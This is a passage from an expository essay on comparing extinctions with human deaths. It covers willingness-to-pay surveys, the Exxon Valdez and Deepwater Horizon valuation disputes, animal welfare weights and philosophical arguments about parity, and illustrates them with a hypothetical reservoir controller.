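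The meta-analyses agree more on which animals people favour. Subroy and colleagues found an average willingness to pay (WTP) of $572 for charismatic species, mostly large vertebrates such as elephants and pandas, and $106 for others. Richardson and Loomis estimated the premium for charismatic species at about 115% and 180% in two of their equations, but it disappeared in their full linear model. None of the fish in their data counted as charismatic, so it is hard to separate the effect of charisma from that of not being a fish. A 2018 meta-analysis led by Amuakwa Mensah found that WTP rises when a species is both charismatic and threatened.

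People also pay more attention to individual animals they have heard of. The National Parks Conservation Association's *The Charisma Premium* models wildlife watchers as getting much more value from seeing a famous animal. This can distort how managers treat other animals. According to the National Park Service's *The Celebrity Effect*, managers gave the bear known as Grizzly 399 a security detail when she walked through town, but would have relocated or removed an ordinary bear.

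If the reservoir's fish were valued according to which animals the public prefers, their value would be low. Even so, $106 from each of about 20 million households would raise *k* above 200, so the number of households counted can matter more than how much people like the species.

### Why the values cannot be added

The International Union for Conservation of Nature lists more than 48,000 species as threatened. If an average household paid $414 to save each one, it would pay nearly $20 million in total. An average household doesn't have that much money, so at least one step in the calculation is wrong.

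The surveys usually asked about one species, as if it were the only one that needed money. A household that would pay $20 for the fish when asked about it first would pay less after paying for 500 other species, because it would have less money left and might feel that saving similar fish had already achieved much of what it wanted. Economists call this a sequence effect, and Carson and Czajkowski note that standard theory can account for it. To value a plan that protects hundreds of species, a researcher should ask about the whole plan. Respondents may still offer a lot. A post on Pannell Discussions (2022) reports that the amounts Australians said they would pay came to many times the cost of conserving all the country's threatened species, though the payments were hypothetical.

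Adding up separate losses can also understate the total harm when species are being lost. Banzhaf quotes Leopold's example of a neighbourhood with six vacant lots where children play ball. Building on the first few might count as development, but building on the sixth would be stupid. Likewise, losing the last native fish species in a river may be worse than losing the first of ten.

Newer evidence supports the idea that scarcity changes how species compare with money. *Scarcity, willingness to pay for species, and imperfect substitutability with market goods* (Conte, Addicott and Millerhaller, 2025) matched estimates of willingness to pay (WTP) with data on each species' abundance. Across all species, the income elasticity of WTP was 0.44 to 0.51, so doubling income would raise WTP by roughly 40%. For critically endangered species it was 1.135, so doubling income would more than double WTP.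 Under the model's assumptions, this means market goods substitute fairly well for common species but poorly for species close to extinction.

A fixed price per species, such as the one in the Japanese system LIME3, doesn't account for any of this. It may be a tolerable approximation for a single dam, but it is a bad guide to a policy that affects thousands of species.

### India's vultures and double counting

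Some species keep people alive. *The Social Costs of Keystone Species Collapse* (Frank and Sudarshan, 2024) estimates how many people died because India lost its vultures, which may once have numbered more than 50 million. In 1994, farmers began treating cattle with diclofenac, a painkiller that had become cheap after a patent expired. Vultures that ate the treated carcasses died of kidney failure, and the population fell by more than 95% within a few years. Researchers did not identify the cause until 2004.

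Vultures can strip a dead cow to the bone in 40 minutes. Without them, carcasses rotted in the open or in rivers, feeding dogs and rats that spread rabies and other diseases.

Nobody had counted vultures in each district before the collapse, so Frank and Sudarshan used maps of the birds' ranges to classify districts as well or poorly suited to the three affected species. They then compared how death rates changed in the two groups after 1994. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. In the 153 districts with complete records, death rates in the two groups followed similar trends from 1988 to 1993 and then diverged.

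In their preferred estimate, the districts that suited vultures had 0.48 extra deaths per 1,000 people a year by 2000–2005, or 4.7% of the earlier national death rate. They calculate that this amounts to 104,386 extra deaths a year, and multiply that number by an Indian value of a statistical life (VSL) of $665,000 to get a cost of $69.4 billion a year. With the US Environmental Protection Agency's VSL of $10.7 million, the same deaths would cost about $1.1 trillion a year.

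The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Before allowing for separate trends in each state, Frank and Sudarshan estimated 1.26 extra deaths per 1,000 for the same years. When they used up to 324 districts and allowed for differences between states, the estimate fell to between 0.16 and 0.26, too imprecise to rule out zero. The estimates for urban areas were more robust, at 0.61 to 0.65. Deaths also rose more where there were many livestock, as the carcass explanation predicts, but that difference shrank under the strictest controls.

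Few species have effects this large. Vultures disposed of carcasses, which no other animal in India did well, and the country had almost no incinerators to replace them. Still, the study shows that part of a species' value can be the human lives it saves, which an analyst may already have counted elsewhere.

The reservoir example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the fish eats mosquito larvae, so its extinction would cause 50 deaths from disease, and its existence value is equivalent to another 130. Then *k* is 180, and policy P does less harm. But if the surveyed households knew about the mosquitoes, their answers may already include what they would pay to avoid the disease. An analyst who takes a survey value equivalent to 180 deaths and adds the 50 disease deaths again gets 230, and the controller wrongly switches to F.

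The safest way to avoid double counting is to record the 50 deaths with the other human deaths and tell survey respondents that health effects are being counted separately. Relying on the survey alone would also work, but most people don't know enough about disease ecology to value the protection they get from a fish, just as few Indians in 1993 could have put a sensible price on vultures.

### The species and its members

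So far the fish has counted only as a species, but a species can't feel pain. A species' survival is different from the welfare of its members, and a policy can improve one by harming the other.

In 2024 the US Fish and Wildlife Service approved a plan to shoot up to about 450,000 barred owls over 30 years. Barred owls spread from eastern North America into the forests of the Pacific coast during the twentieth century, where they displace the threatened northern spotted owl. There is good evidence that killing barred owls helps. In *Invader removal triggers competitive release in a threatened avian predator* (2021), Wiens and colleagues found that spotted owl populations fell by 0.2% a year in areas where they had removed barred owls and by 12.1% a year in areas where they hadn't.

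The plan is hard to defend if each owl's life counts equally, because it kills hundreds of thousands of birds to help a population that numbers in the thousands. It makes sense if the spotted owl's survival has value beyond the lives of the birds alive today. Richardson and Loomis report that US households would pay about $130 a year for the northern spotted owl, based on the owl survey with the 46% response rate. But that survey was about preserving old-growth forest, and respondents might have answered differently if the method had been shooting other owls.

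The Glen Canyon releases described in the first section involve a similar trade-off, because they strand young trout to help the humpback chub. A controller that counts only extinction risk gives the trout no weight, while one that counts only welfare gives the last thousand chub no more weight than any other thousand fish.

### Putting animal welfare on a human scale

To include the trout, an analyst has to compare what a fish feels with what a person feels. The research organisation Rethink Priorities published the best-known estimates in 2023. It estimated each species' welfare range, the difference between the best and the worst that a member can feel, and set the human range at 1.

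They assumed that welfare consists of pleasant and unpleasant experience. They then reviewed the evidence on some 90 traits, such as whether an animal will accept pain to get a reward, and used several models of how those traits might relate to the intensity of experience. They also adjusted the results for the probability that the species feels anything at all. Some of the estimates are:

| Animal | Median | 5th to 95th percentile |
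|---|---|---|
| Pig | 0.515 | 0.005–1.031 |
| Chicken | 0.332 | 0.002–0.869 |
| Carp | 0.089 | 0–0.568 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0–0.513 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0–1.149 |

A figure of 0.332 for chickens compares how much a chicken's welfare can change with how much a person's can over the same length of time. It does not mean that three chickens are worth one person, because people live much longer than chickens, and the value of a life might also depend on things other than how it feels.

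*Monetizing Animal Welfare Impacts for Benefit–Cost Analysis* (Budolfson, Espinosa, Fischer and Treich, 2024) proposes using such weights in government decisions. An analyst would estimate how many animals a policy affects, how much it changes their quality of life and for how long, then multiply these estimates together and by the weight for the species. The result is in human-equivalent quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), which already have a monetary value. In ordinary cost-benefit analysis, by contrast, an animal's suffering counts only if someone would pay to prevent it.

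Suppose a sudden drop in the reservoir's releases strands 100,000 trout, and each suffers for an hour before dying. Suppose also that this hour is as bad for the fish as an hour in full health would be good. With the median weight for salmon, the suffering equals 100,000 × 0.056 = 5,600 human hours, or 0.64 QALYs. At $267,500 per year of life, the figure derived earlier from a VSL of $10.7 million, the suffering is valued at about $170,000. The 95th-percentile weight raises this to about $1.6 million.

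The total can be far larger if the fish's deaths count as well as their pain. If each trout would have lived another year in full health, the loss is 5,600 QALYs, worth $1.5 billion and equivalent to 140 human deaths. If most young trout would have starved or been eaten within days, the loss is tiny. If their lives contain more suffering than pleasure, killing them quickly might count as a benefit. Biologists know little about how good a trout's life is, and this uncertainty matters at least as much as the choice of weight.

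The most obvious objection to the weights is that they are very uncertain. The upper figure for chickens is more than 400 times the lower one, and different assumptions can also change the estimates a lot. A chicken has about 220 million neurons and a person about 86 billion, so if intensity of experience were proportional to neuron count, a chicken's weight would be about 0.003. Rethink Priorities' researchers argue that neuron counts are a poor measure on their own, but there is no direct test of any of these models.

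Some critics would reject the comparison even if the estimates were right. In *How to Count Animals, more or less* (2019), the philosopher Shelly Kagan argues that animals have a lower moral status than people, so the same amount of welfare matters less in an animal than in a person. Welfare ranges don't account for moral status, so an analyst who agreed with Kagan would need to apply a further discount, whose size no experiment could determine.

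Animals might also dominate every calculation. The United States slaughters more than 9 billion chickens a year, most of them about seven weeks old, so well over a billion are alive at any time. At a weight of 0.332, they would count for roughly as much as the country's entire human population. That total isn't necessarily a mistake, since the chickens may be suffering that much, but an error in one speculative weight could outweigh everything else in the analysis. A builder would therefore do better to report the animals' welfare on a separate line, with its range, before deciding whether to add it to the deaths.

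Even when the welfare cost is on a separate line, it can overlap with the survey value of the species. Some households that would pay $20 to save the fish may be thinking partly of the suffering that a drying river would cause. Adding the welfare cost would count that part of their concern twice.

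## Can survey values be trusted? The contingent valuation dispute

Many of the species values in the previous section come from contingent valuation, a survey method that asks people what they would pay for a specific change, or how they would vote on it. *Contingent Valuation* (Carson 2012) reports thousands of such studies in over 130 countries. Economists have argued over the method since the Exxon Valdez oil spill in 1989, often as paid experts on opposite sides of a legal claim. Some critics would give its results no weight in public decisions, while defenders think careful surveys produce usable values.

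### From a scenario to a number

A contingent valuation survey describes a problem, a plan the government is considering and a way of paying for it, usually a tax or utility charge that households can't avoid. Researchers test drafts in focus groups and pilot studies. The Exxon Valdez questionnaire was 39 pages long, with another 14 pages of maps and photographs.

For the reservoir's fish, the survey might explain that the species will certainly die out unless the dam's operator changes its releases, and that the change would cost each household a one-time tax of $20. The respondent then votes for or against the plan. Other respondents see other amounts, which the researchers assign at random. A single vote reveals little, since a person who accepts $20 might have accepted $21 or $2,000, but votes at several prices trace out a curve. Suppose they come out like this:

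| One-time tax | Votes in favour |
|---|---|
| $5 | 70% |
| $10 | 58% |
| $20 | 42% |
| $40 | 25% |
| $80 | 11% |

Support passes 50% somewhere between $10 and $20, and a straight line between those points puts the median willingness to pay (WTP) at $15. To find a minimum for the average, researchers can assume that each person would pay only the highest listed price they would accept. That means multiplying each step in price by the share who accept the higher price:

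5 × 0.70 + 5 × 0.58 + 10 × 0.42 + 20 × 0.25 + 40 × 0.11 = $20

The choice between median and average can decide what the controller does. With 130 million US households and a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10.7 million, *k*, the number of deaths that count as much as one extinction, is about 182 using the median and 243 using the average. Policies P and F tie at *k* = 200, so the controller would choose P using the median and F using the average. The average is the right figure for the total loss, because multiplying it by the number of households gives the total they would pay. The median is the highest tax that would win a referendum.

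Researchers often fit a smooth curve to the votes instead. In a logit model, the share in favour at price *A* is

1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* + *bA*)))

where *b* is negative. The share is 50% when *A* = −*a*/*b*, which gives the median. Whitehead, Haab and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation*, applied six estimation methods to a textbook example in which support falls from 91% at $5 to 2% at $50. All six gave between $18 and $21.

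They found that real surveys are much messier. In 120 data sets from 51 articles, 22% of the comparisons between prices showed support rising as the price went up, which can happen by chance in small samples. Near the top of the price range, an average of 23% of respondents still said yes, and nobody knows how much more they would have paid. If the 11% who accept $80 in the fish survey would pay $200 on average, the minimum average rises from $20 to about $33. When few people accept even the lowest price, a simple logit model can give a negative value, as if the typical respondent would have to be paid to accept an improvement. This happened in 18% of the data sets.

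### Exxon Valdez and the birds

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska's Prince William Sound and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. The state hired a team that included Carson to estimate what the American public had lost. The team asked households across the country to vote on a programme to prevent a similar spill, then multiplied the median WTP of about $31 by some 91 million households to get nearly $3 billion. Another group of economists estimated the loss from cancelled recreation trips in the sound at $4 million. Most people who would have paid to prevent another spill were never going to visit, so almost all of the larger figure was existence value.

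Exxon settled for roughly $3 billion, including about $2 billion spent on response and restoration. The match between the settlement and the survey's estimate is poor evidence that the survey was accurate. Carson notes that the outcome of a trial would also have depended on whether maritime law limited Exxon's liability and how much of its spending counted towards that liability.

Exxon funded research by critics. In the best-known study, published in 1993, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people in shopping malls what they would pay to stop birds from dying in oil. One group considered 2,000 birds, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88.

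Carson objects that the questionnaire also described the deaths as "much less than 1%" of the bird population, "less than 1%" and "about 2%". An ecologist with that information might also have seen little difference between them. Michael Hanemann later repeated the study in the same malls with losses of 1% and 10%, and found that people would pay significantly more to prevent the larger loss. This is a good defence if respondents cared about the survival of the population, but it fails if they cared about the individual birds, because 200,000 deaths are 100 times as many as 2,000.

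The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) then convened a panel under Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, both Nobel laureates in economics. In 1993 the panel concluded that well-conducted surveys could give courts a starting point for assessing damages, including lost existence value, but it set demanding conditions. It wanted professional interviewers to question a random sample in person, ask about WTP in the form of a referendum, and remind people of their budgets and of other places they might care about. It also wanted a scope test, which checks whether people value a larger amount of a good at least as highly as a smaller amount.

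In *Contingent Valuation: Is Some Number Better than No Number?* (1994), Diamond and Hausman argued that because existence value can't be inferred from market data, survey answers have to be consistent with each other to be credible. They knew of no survey that had passed the necessary tests, and concluded that the method was unsuitable for both damage claims and cost-benefit analysis.

Eighteen years later, Hausman (2012), in *Contingent Valuation: From Dubious to Hopeless*, found that little had changed. He argued that surveys exaggerate what people would pay, give very different values for gains and losses, and fail to respond properly to the size of the good. Haab, Interis and colleagues (2013), in *From Hopeless to Curious?*, replied that he had reviewed the literature selectively. They argued that dismissing the method was unwarranted, but did not claim that the matter was settled in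 its favour.

### Do people exaggerate what they would pay?

Economists call the gap between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay hypothetical bias. Experiments usually find some when they compare people told that they will really have to pay with people told that nothing depends on their answers. James Murphy and colleagues pooled such experiments in 2005 and found that the median ratio of hypothetical to real values was 1.35, though a few ratios were far higher. If the fish survey overstated WTP by the median ratio, the true average would be about $14.80 and *k* would fall from 243 to 180, which favours P.

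Carson doubts that these experiments reveal much about a good survey, which tries to convince people that their answers have consequences. Suppose the fish is worth $30 to Ana and $10 to Ben, and the tax is $20. If the vote affects only whether the plan goes ahead, Ana does best by voting for it and Ben by voting against it, so neither has a reason to lie. Such a question is called incentive compatible. The payment must be compulsory, and there must be a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, because Ana might refuse $20 if she expected a cheaper offer later.

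The question must also be consequential, which means respondents care about the outcome and believe both that their answers might influence the government and that they would have to pay if the plan went ahead. Requests for donations don't meet these conditions. Someone who wants the fish saved can promise $50 to encourage a fundraising campaign, then let others pay. This helps explain why people pledge more than they give, and it makes donation surveys a poor source of values.

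Incentives can remove a reason to lie, but they can't give people a considered opinion about a fish they have only just heard of. Hausman believes that many respondents are "essentially inventing their answers on the fly". Even a sincere answer might have been different a week later.

Surveys do better in comparisons with real behaviour than in the experiments. Carson and colleagues compared 616 pairs of estimates from 83 studies. Each pair had one estimate from a survey and one from behaviour, such as travelling to a fishing site or buying a house near an amenity. On average, the survey value was 0.89 times the behavioural one. But these studies covered goods that people use, so they are only indirect evidence of whether surveys can measure existence value. Carson and colleagues also found signs of publication bias, since published ratios tended to be either close to one or very large.

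Real ballots resemble the fish survey more closely. In a few US cases, such as a vote on open space in Corvallis, Oregon, researchers compared a survey with a referendum on nearly the same question. Kling, Phaneuf and Zhao (2012), in *From Exxon to BP*, found that the two agreed well, and Carson adds that surveys understate support when analysts count "don't know" as "no". This is the best evidence that hypothetical bias can be small. But local voters probably know more about a nearby park than people in other states would know about the reservoir's fish.

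### Paying to keep a species, or being paid to lose it

Knetsch (1994), in *Environmental Valuation*, argues that the correct measure of environmental damage is willingness to accept (WTA), the compensation people would demand, and that it is usually far larger than WTP. Horowitz and McConnell (2002) reviewed many studies and found that WTA averaged about seven times WTP. Hausman sees no sound way to do cost-benefit analysis while the two figures are so far apart.

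The gap between what people would pay to keep something and what they would demand to give it up is weak evidence against surveys, because Horowitz and McConnell found similar gaps when real money changed hands. Economic theory also predicts it. Hanemann showed in 1991 that the gap depends on how well money can replace what a person loses. Money can't replace a fish species the way it can replace a car, so even a perfectly consistent person might demand far more for losing the species than they would pay to keep it. Psychologists add that people feel losses more strongly than equal gains. Carson cites Kling and colleagues as noting that the gap also tends to grow in models where people make decisions over time. Whitehead (2013), who co-wrote the reply to Hausman with Haab, calls this debate "far from settled".

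The choice between WTP and WTA depends partly on who is entitled to what. If the public has a right to the fish's survival, WTA is the natural measure of its loss. Multiplying the fish's value by seven would raise *k* from 243 to about 1,700, but it would treat the fish and the valley's residents differently, because the VSL is based on WTP. Residents who face a higher flood risk under policy F also lose something. An analyst who uses WTA for the fish should therefore use it for the deaths as well, and *k* might then change much less.

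### Do the values respond to the size of the harm?

Carson reviewed the evidence on scope in 1997 and found 30 tests in which people would pay significantly more for a larger good. Two of the best surveys concerned DDT deposits off Los Angeles and a conservation zone at Kakadu in Australia. In each, people would pay almost twice as much for the larger good. These results refute the claim that survey values never respond to scope, but they do not show how often survey values do respond.

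In 2012, Desvousges, Kristy Mathews and Kenneth Train counted published studies and found that only slightly more than a third clearly passed, while the rest failed or had mixed results. Whitehead (2024), in *They doth protest too much, methinks*, calls this count superficial because researchers who honestly report several analyses can end up in the "mixed" group. One of his own papers counted as a pass only because a reviewer called its extra analyses "nonsense" and the editor agreed, which left a single passing result in the published version. This weakens the critics' count, but it also suggests that some of the passes are less reliable than they look.

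The statistical method can affect the result too. Whitehead and colleagues repeated 52 between-group comparisons from 16 studies. Methods that do not assume a smooth curve were more likely to find a significant difference than those that do.

A statistically significant difference can still be too small to make sense. Whitehead proposes measuring scope elasticity, the percentage by which WTP rises when the size of the good rises by 1%. In the mall study, the elasticity between 2,000 and 200,000 birds was only about 0.02. An elasticity of 1 would mean that WTP rises in proportion to the size of the good, but few economists expect that, since the thousandth bird may matter less to people than the first. There is no agreed minimum, so critics and defenders can accept the same elasticity and still disagree about whether it is high enough.

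Carson accepts that survey answers often respond poorly to scope when the questions are about small probabilities, or about separate species that one programme would protect. The first problem affects the controller, which has to value changes such as a fall in extinction risk from 3% to 2%. Suppose each household would pay $20 to prevent certain extinction. If harm is linear in probability, a reduction of one percentage point is worth 20 cents. But if asked directly about one percentage point, the same people might say $5, because that seems a reasonable amount to give to a good cause. Scaling up from $5 gives $500 per household for certain extinction and a *k* of about 6,000. The question about certain extinction is probably easier to understand, but scaling its answer down assumes that harm is linear in probability, and respondents may not share that assumption.

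### The adding-up test

Critics have also proposed a stricter test. Suppose a household would pay $20 to save both a fish and a river mussel, or $15 to save the fish alone. A researcher then tells a similar household that the government has already saved the fish and charged the household $15 for it, and asks what it would pay to save the mussel too. The answer should be $5, because the two payments together buy what the $20 would have bought. If the household offers $14, the separate values add up to $29 instead of $20, and the survey fails the test.

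Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2015), in *An Adding-up Test on Contingent Valuations of River and Lake Quality*, ran such a test with a survey that other economists had designed for a lawsuit over pollution in Oklahoma. They divided the water improvements into four steps. People would pay an average of $200 for the whole programme, and $187, $97, $144 and $181 for the steps. The steps add up to $609, about three times the value of the whole.

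In *A Comment on "An Adding Up Test on Contingent Valuations"*, Whitehead (2017) objected that the survey had not properly told people they had already paid for the earlier steps. The survey also used 980 volunteers from an online panel instead of a random sample interviewed in person, and support sometimes rose with the price. When he estimated WTP in three other ways, two of them no longer showed a statistically significant gap.

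Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2020), in *Reply to Whitehead*, answered that respondents knew earlier steps were already in place, and that the effect of having paid for them was too small to matter. They also criticized his calculations. One of his passing results depended on adding medians, although the sum of medians need not equal the median of the sum. Another required many people to place a negative value on cleaner water. They found similar irregularities in Whitehead's own data. In 12 of his 15 data sets, support rose at some point as the price increased.

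Whitehead later admitted one statistical error but stood by his conclusion, because a different method gave margins of error wide enough to include both totals. This defence is weak, because wide margins mean the data are too noisy to rule out consistency, and even in his two passing results the steps added up to well over $100 more than the whole. His better argument is that a cheap online survey cannot discredit expensive ones. Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016), in *On the adequacy of scope test results*, had already objected to an earlier attempt to treat their original Oklahoma survey as an adding-up test.

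Both sides have had money at stake. According to Whitehead, BP funded work by Desvousges, Mathews and Train to discredit contingent valuation after its 2010 oil spill. Whitehead worked for the state of Florida on the same spill, and Carson led the economic part of the government's case against Exxon. Given these interests, their data and arguments deserve more attention than their conclusions.

The test may also require more consistency than people have. In one experiment, students failed a similar test with coffee and pizza, which they bought all the time. Desvousges and colleagues concluded that either the survey had not drawn truthful answers or people's real preferences did not fit standard theory. Either way, the result is a problem for an automated system that adds up survey values, because someone could triple the apparent benefit of a river clean-up by entering it as four projects.

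### The Deepwater Horizon survey

The largest recent test of the method followed the 2010 explosion on BP's Deepwater Horizon rig, which released about 134 million gallons of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. Economists and survey researchers working for the government trustees of the Gulf's natural resources spent more than three years designing a survey. Nearly 150 interviewers then questioned 3,656 adults in their homes between October 2013 and July 2014, with a response rate of 48%. The US Department of Commerce wrote to households to tell them that the study mattered for policy.

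The interviewers explained that another spill would happen within 15 years and that a programme could prevent its harm in return for a one-time tax. One group heard about oiled marshes, dead birds and lost recreation trips. The other also heard about harm to dolphins, deep-water corals, snails, young fish and young sea turtles. The shares voting for the programme were as follows:

| Tax | Smaller set of injuries | Larger set of injuries |
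|---|---|---|
| $15 | 52.2% | 57.7% |
| $65 | 43.5% | 48.8% |
| $135 | 35.6% | 38.0% |
| $265 | 28.3% | 34.6% |
| $435 | 24.2% | 28.1% |

Support fell as the price rose in both groups, and at every price it was higher for the larger set of injuries. The researchers estimated average willingness to pay at no less than $136 for the smaller set and $153 for the larger one. They multiplied $153 by 112.6 million households to get a total of $17.2 billion, which they published in 2017. By then, BP had agreed to pay $20.8 billion, including $8.8 billion for damage to natural resources.

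The survey passed its scope test, but a critic could call the response weak because adding dolphins, turtles and the rest raised the average by only 12%. But the median roughly doubled, from about $28 to $58, if estimated by drawing a straight line between the two lowest prices. Using the median would also cut the total from $17.2 billion to about $6.5 billion. Some of the 42% who rejected even a $15 tax may have valued the Gulf highly but refused to pay for BP's mistake, or objected to putting a price on nature.

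### Does a survey value deserve zero weight?

Hausman concludes that contingent valuation should have "zero weight in public decision-making" until its problems are solved. Carson replies that without it, analysts give existence value a weight of zero, "which is never likely to be the right choice". Both statements need qualifying. Even without a survey or a dollar figure, Congress can give the fish's survival as much weight as it likes. Diamond and Hausman had such a legislature in mind when they argued that the choice was between relying on Congress with a survey and relying on it without one.

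The reservoir controller has no such discretion, so a fish left out of its objective has a weight of zero, just as an unpriced death does. Leaving out the fish's value is therefore safe only if something else protects the fish, such as a limit on extinction risk, and that limit also implies an exchange rate.

Hausman prefers to assess environmental damage through habitat equivalency analysis instead of surveys. Officials work out what it would cost to restore an environment or replace what was lost. The OECD describes his reliance on experts as controversial. The method can work for a small area of marsh with a similar marsh next to it. Carson warns that, taken to an extreme, it would let someone destroy the wetlands of San Francisco Bay and compensate by restoring prairie in Nebraska. There is no replacement for a fish that lives only in the damaged habitat. Experts could estimate the cost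 of keeping the species alive in tanks, but this would not show whether the species was worth that much.

An elected body could also set *k* directly. It would have more right to do so than a survey firm, but its members would still need some idea of what the public thinks, and a good survey can help with that. If they have no idea whether *k* should be 1 or 100,000, they can learn a lot from a study that puts it between 100 and 2,000, even though that study can't show whether *k* is above or below 200.

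The best surveys therefore deserve some weight, but the worst deserve little or none. The mall study, for instance, is almost useless for deciding how much more to spend on saving 200,000 birds than on saving 2,000.

### Checking a number before using it

In 2017, Robert Johnston and colleagues published guidance to update the 1993 panel's, covering other kinds of stated-preference survey and the reuse of old values in new decisions. Whitehead and colleagues note that it recommends a single yes-or-no question, because of its incentives and the evidence that the answers are valid. They warn, however, that even this format often produces poor data. Before a builder puts a survey value into a controller, it should meet these conditions:

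- The survey described the same change that the decision would cause. A value for "protecting the fish" does not fit a one-point change in extinction risk.
- Respondents believed that the plan would work, that their answers could affect it and that they would have to pay.
- The researchers drew a random sample, and the total includes a stated assumption about people who did not answer.
- Support falls as the price rises, and few people still say yes at the highest price. A share of 20% or more leaves the average very uncertain.
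- The value rises with the size of the harm, by an amount that makes sense. Researchers can apply this test to the exchange rates implied by a language model's answers as well.
- The result survives a change of statistical method, and the analyst has explained the choice between median and average.
- If the decision affects several species or places, respondents valued them together.
- The analysis uses WTP for both the deaths and the species, or WTA for both.
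- The remaining error is too small to change the decision. The controller switches policies when the fish is worth about $16.50 per US household, so a survey that puts the average between $14 and $26 cannot choose between P and F.

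## Can lives and species be compared at all?

A better survey might narrow the range of plausible values for *k*, the number of deaths that count as much as one extinction, but it can't show that one value in that range is correct, or that policies P and F are comparable at all. The lack of a common unit doesn't show that they are incomparable, because people often compare things that share no unit.

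In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. No unit of creativity covers both music and sculpture, and the question has no obvious answer. But Mozart was clearly more creative than Talentlessi, an invented sculptor who is very bad.

Lives and species can be compared in the same way at the extremes. Most people would refuse to let 3,000 people die to cut the fish's extinction risk by one percentage point. They would also refuse to raise that risk from 2% to 90% to prevent a hundredth of an expected death. Together, these judgments only limit *k* to between about 0.01 and 300,000.

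### The small-improvement argument

P and F are much closer than that. Choosing P saves two expected lives and adds one percentage point of extinction risk. The small-improvement argument is the best-known argument that, in some pairs like this, neither option is better and the two aren't equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces versions of it to the 1950s and gives an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which someone can become either a successful lawyer or a successful clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be.

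To apply the argument to the reservoir, let P+ be a policy just like P except that it causes 0.9 expected deaths instead of 1. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Neither P nor F is better than the other.
2. P+ is better than P.
3. P+ is not better than F.
4. Therefore, P and F are not equally good.

The conclusion follows because anything better than one of two equally good options is also better than the other, so if P and F were equally good, P+ would have to be better than F.

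Nobody who ranks the policies by a single value of *k* can accept all three premises. P and F tie only when *k* is 200, and at that value P+ is better than F, so premise 3 is false. At any other value, premise 1 is false.

Premise 2 is the hardest to deny, since P+ causes fewer deaths and is no worse for the fish. Chang notes that improving one part of something can make the whole worse, as when more pleasure makes a life unbalanced. But preventing deaths seems unlikely to make P+ worse overall, because the policies differ in no other way.

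A critic of premise 3 might say that a tenth of an expected death is enough to make P+ better than F. A defender can reply with a smaller improvement. If P and F were equal, preventing even a thousandth of an expected death would settle the choice, but few people torn between them would find that it did.

A more general worry is that people may be unable to tell which policy is better, since premises 1 and 3 are both judgments about close calls between very different harms. *The small improvement argument* (2008) raises a different doubt, that the argument can't distinguish incomparability from vagueness in the word "better".

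Chang therefore gives a version that doesn't depend on judging any particular pair. It uses a series of policies that each cause one expected death, with extinction risks that rise in tiny steps from 2% to 100%. The first policy is better than F, which has the same 2% extinction risk but three expected deaths. The last is worse than F, at least for anyone who thinks the fish species is worth more than about two lives.

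Now assume that one tiny step, say a thousandth of a percentage point, can't turn a policy that is better than F into one that is worse. Then some policy on the line is neither better nor worse than F. That policy is not equal to F either. If it were, moving half a step one way would make it better and half a step the other way would make it worse. A single step would then separate a better policy from a worse one, which contradicts the assumption.

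### Ignorance of the true ranking

Perhaps one option is always better or the two are exactly equal, and people often don't know which because very different things are hard to compare. Similarly, people who can't tell which of two distant hills is higher don't conclude that neither is. Donald Regan made a similar argument against Joseph Raz in 1989.

Chang replies with a case in which ignorance seems unlikely. You taste a sharp, pungent coffee and a fragrant jasmine tea, and neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea but still not better than the coffee. You seem to know everything relevant, and you are the authority on what tastes better to you.

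Regan could accept this and still say that ignorance explains the cases that matter. Chang's second example is a committee comparing two philosophers' published work. After reading everything and consulting widely, its members conclude that neither has shown more talent. They base this on positive evidence, not just on their failure to find a winner. If such judgments are common and always wrong, the sceptic should explain why people keep making the same mistake.

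The reservoir case is more like the committee's than the tea drinker's. The example fixes the expected deaths and extinction risks, so what people don't know would have to be an ethical fact, for instance that losing the fish is worse than 204 deaths but not as bad as 205. It is hard to say what would make that true. This makes the ignorance view hard to believe for exact values, though it doesn't refute it, and people could still be badly wrong about whether *k* is nearer 10 or 10,000.

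### Incomparability

Raz accepts the premises and concludes that the two careers can't be compared. He calls such options "incommensurable", by which he means incomparable. His view takes people's judgments at face value instead of assuming a hidden ranking. He also thinks that some relationships depend on a refusal to compare. For example, someone who would consider taking money to leave their spouse for a month may be incapable of real companionship. That example is closer to a moral objection to pricing than to evidence about how P and F rank.

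The main difficulty is explaining why lives and species can be compared in extreme cases but not in the cases between them. One explanation is that a policy is better than another only if it dominates it, meaning that it is better on one measure and at least as good on the other. This would make P and F incomparable. But it would also make P incomparable with a policy that lets 3,000 people die to lower the extinction risk by one point, and almost nobody believes that. Defenders of incomparability need to allow some balancing of lives against species, but not so much that P and F become comparable.

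### Parity and the chaining argument

Chang agrees that some options are neither better than, worse than, nor equal to each other, but denies that they must be incomparable. People who knew only the relations "better" and "worse" would call two equally good options incomparable. Chang thinks philosophers have made a similar mistake by overlooking parity, a fourth relation that holds between comparable options when neither is better and they are not equal.

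She defends this with what she calls the chaining argument. Suppose that saving one person's life is neither better nor worse than saving a particular species of river mussel, and that the two aren't equally good. Imagine a series of mussel species, each slightly less important than the last in a single respect. One has a slightly closer living relative, the next filters slightly less of the river's water, and so on. The last species is almost identical to hundreds of surviving species and does nothing that they don't do. Saving the person is clearly better than saving that last species, so those two options are comparable.

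Chang's key premise is that when two things are very different but comparable, a small change to one of them in a single respect can't make them incomparable. The person's life is therefore comparable with the second-least important mussel, then with the third-least important, and eventually with the original one. Since neither the life nor the original mussel is better and they aren't equal, they must be on a par.

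Chang accepts that the premise fails where people can't balance one respect against another. If we could rank policies only by dominance, a policy with a single expected death and a 2.001% extinction risk would be incomparable with F. Cutting that risk to 2% would make the policy better than F, so a tiny change would make the two comparable. The argument won't persuade someone who thinks that lives and species can never be balanced, though that person still faces the problem of the 3,000 deaths.

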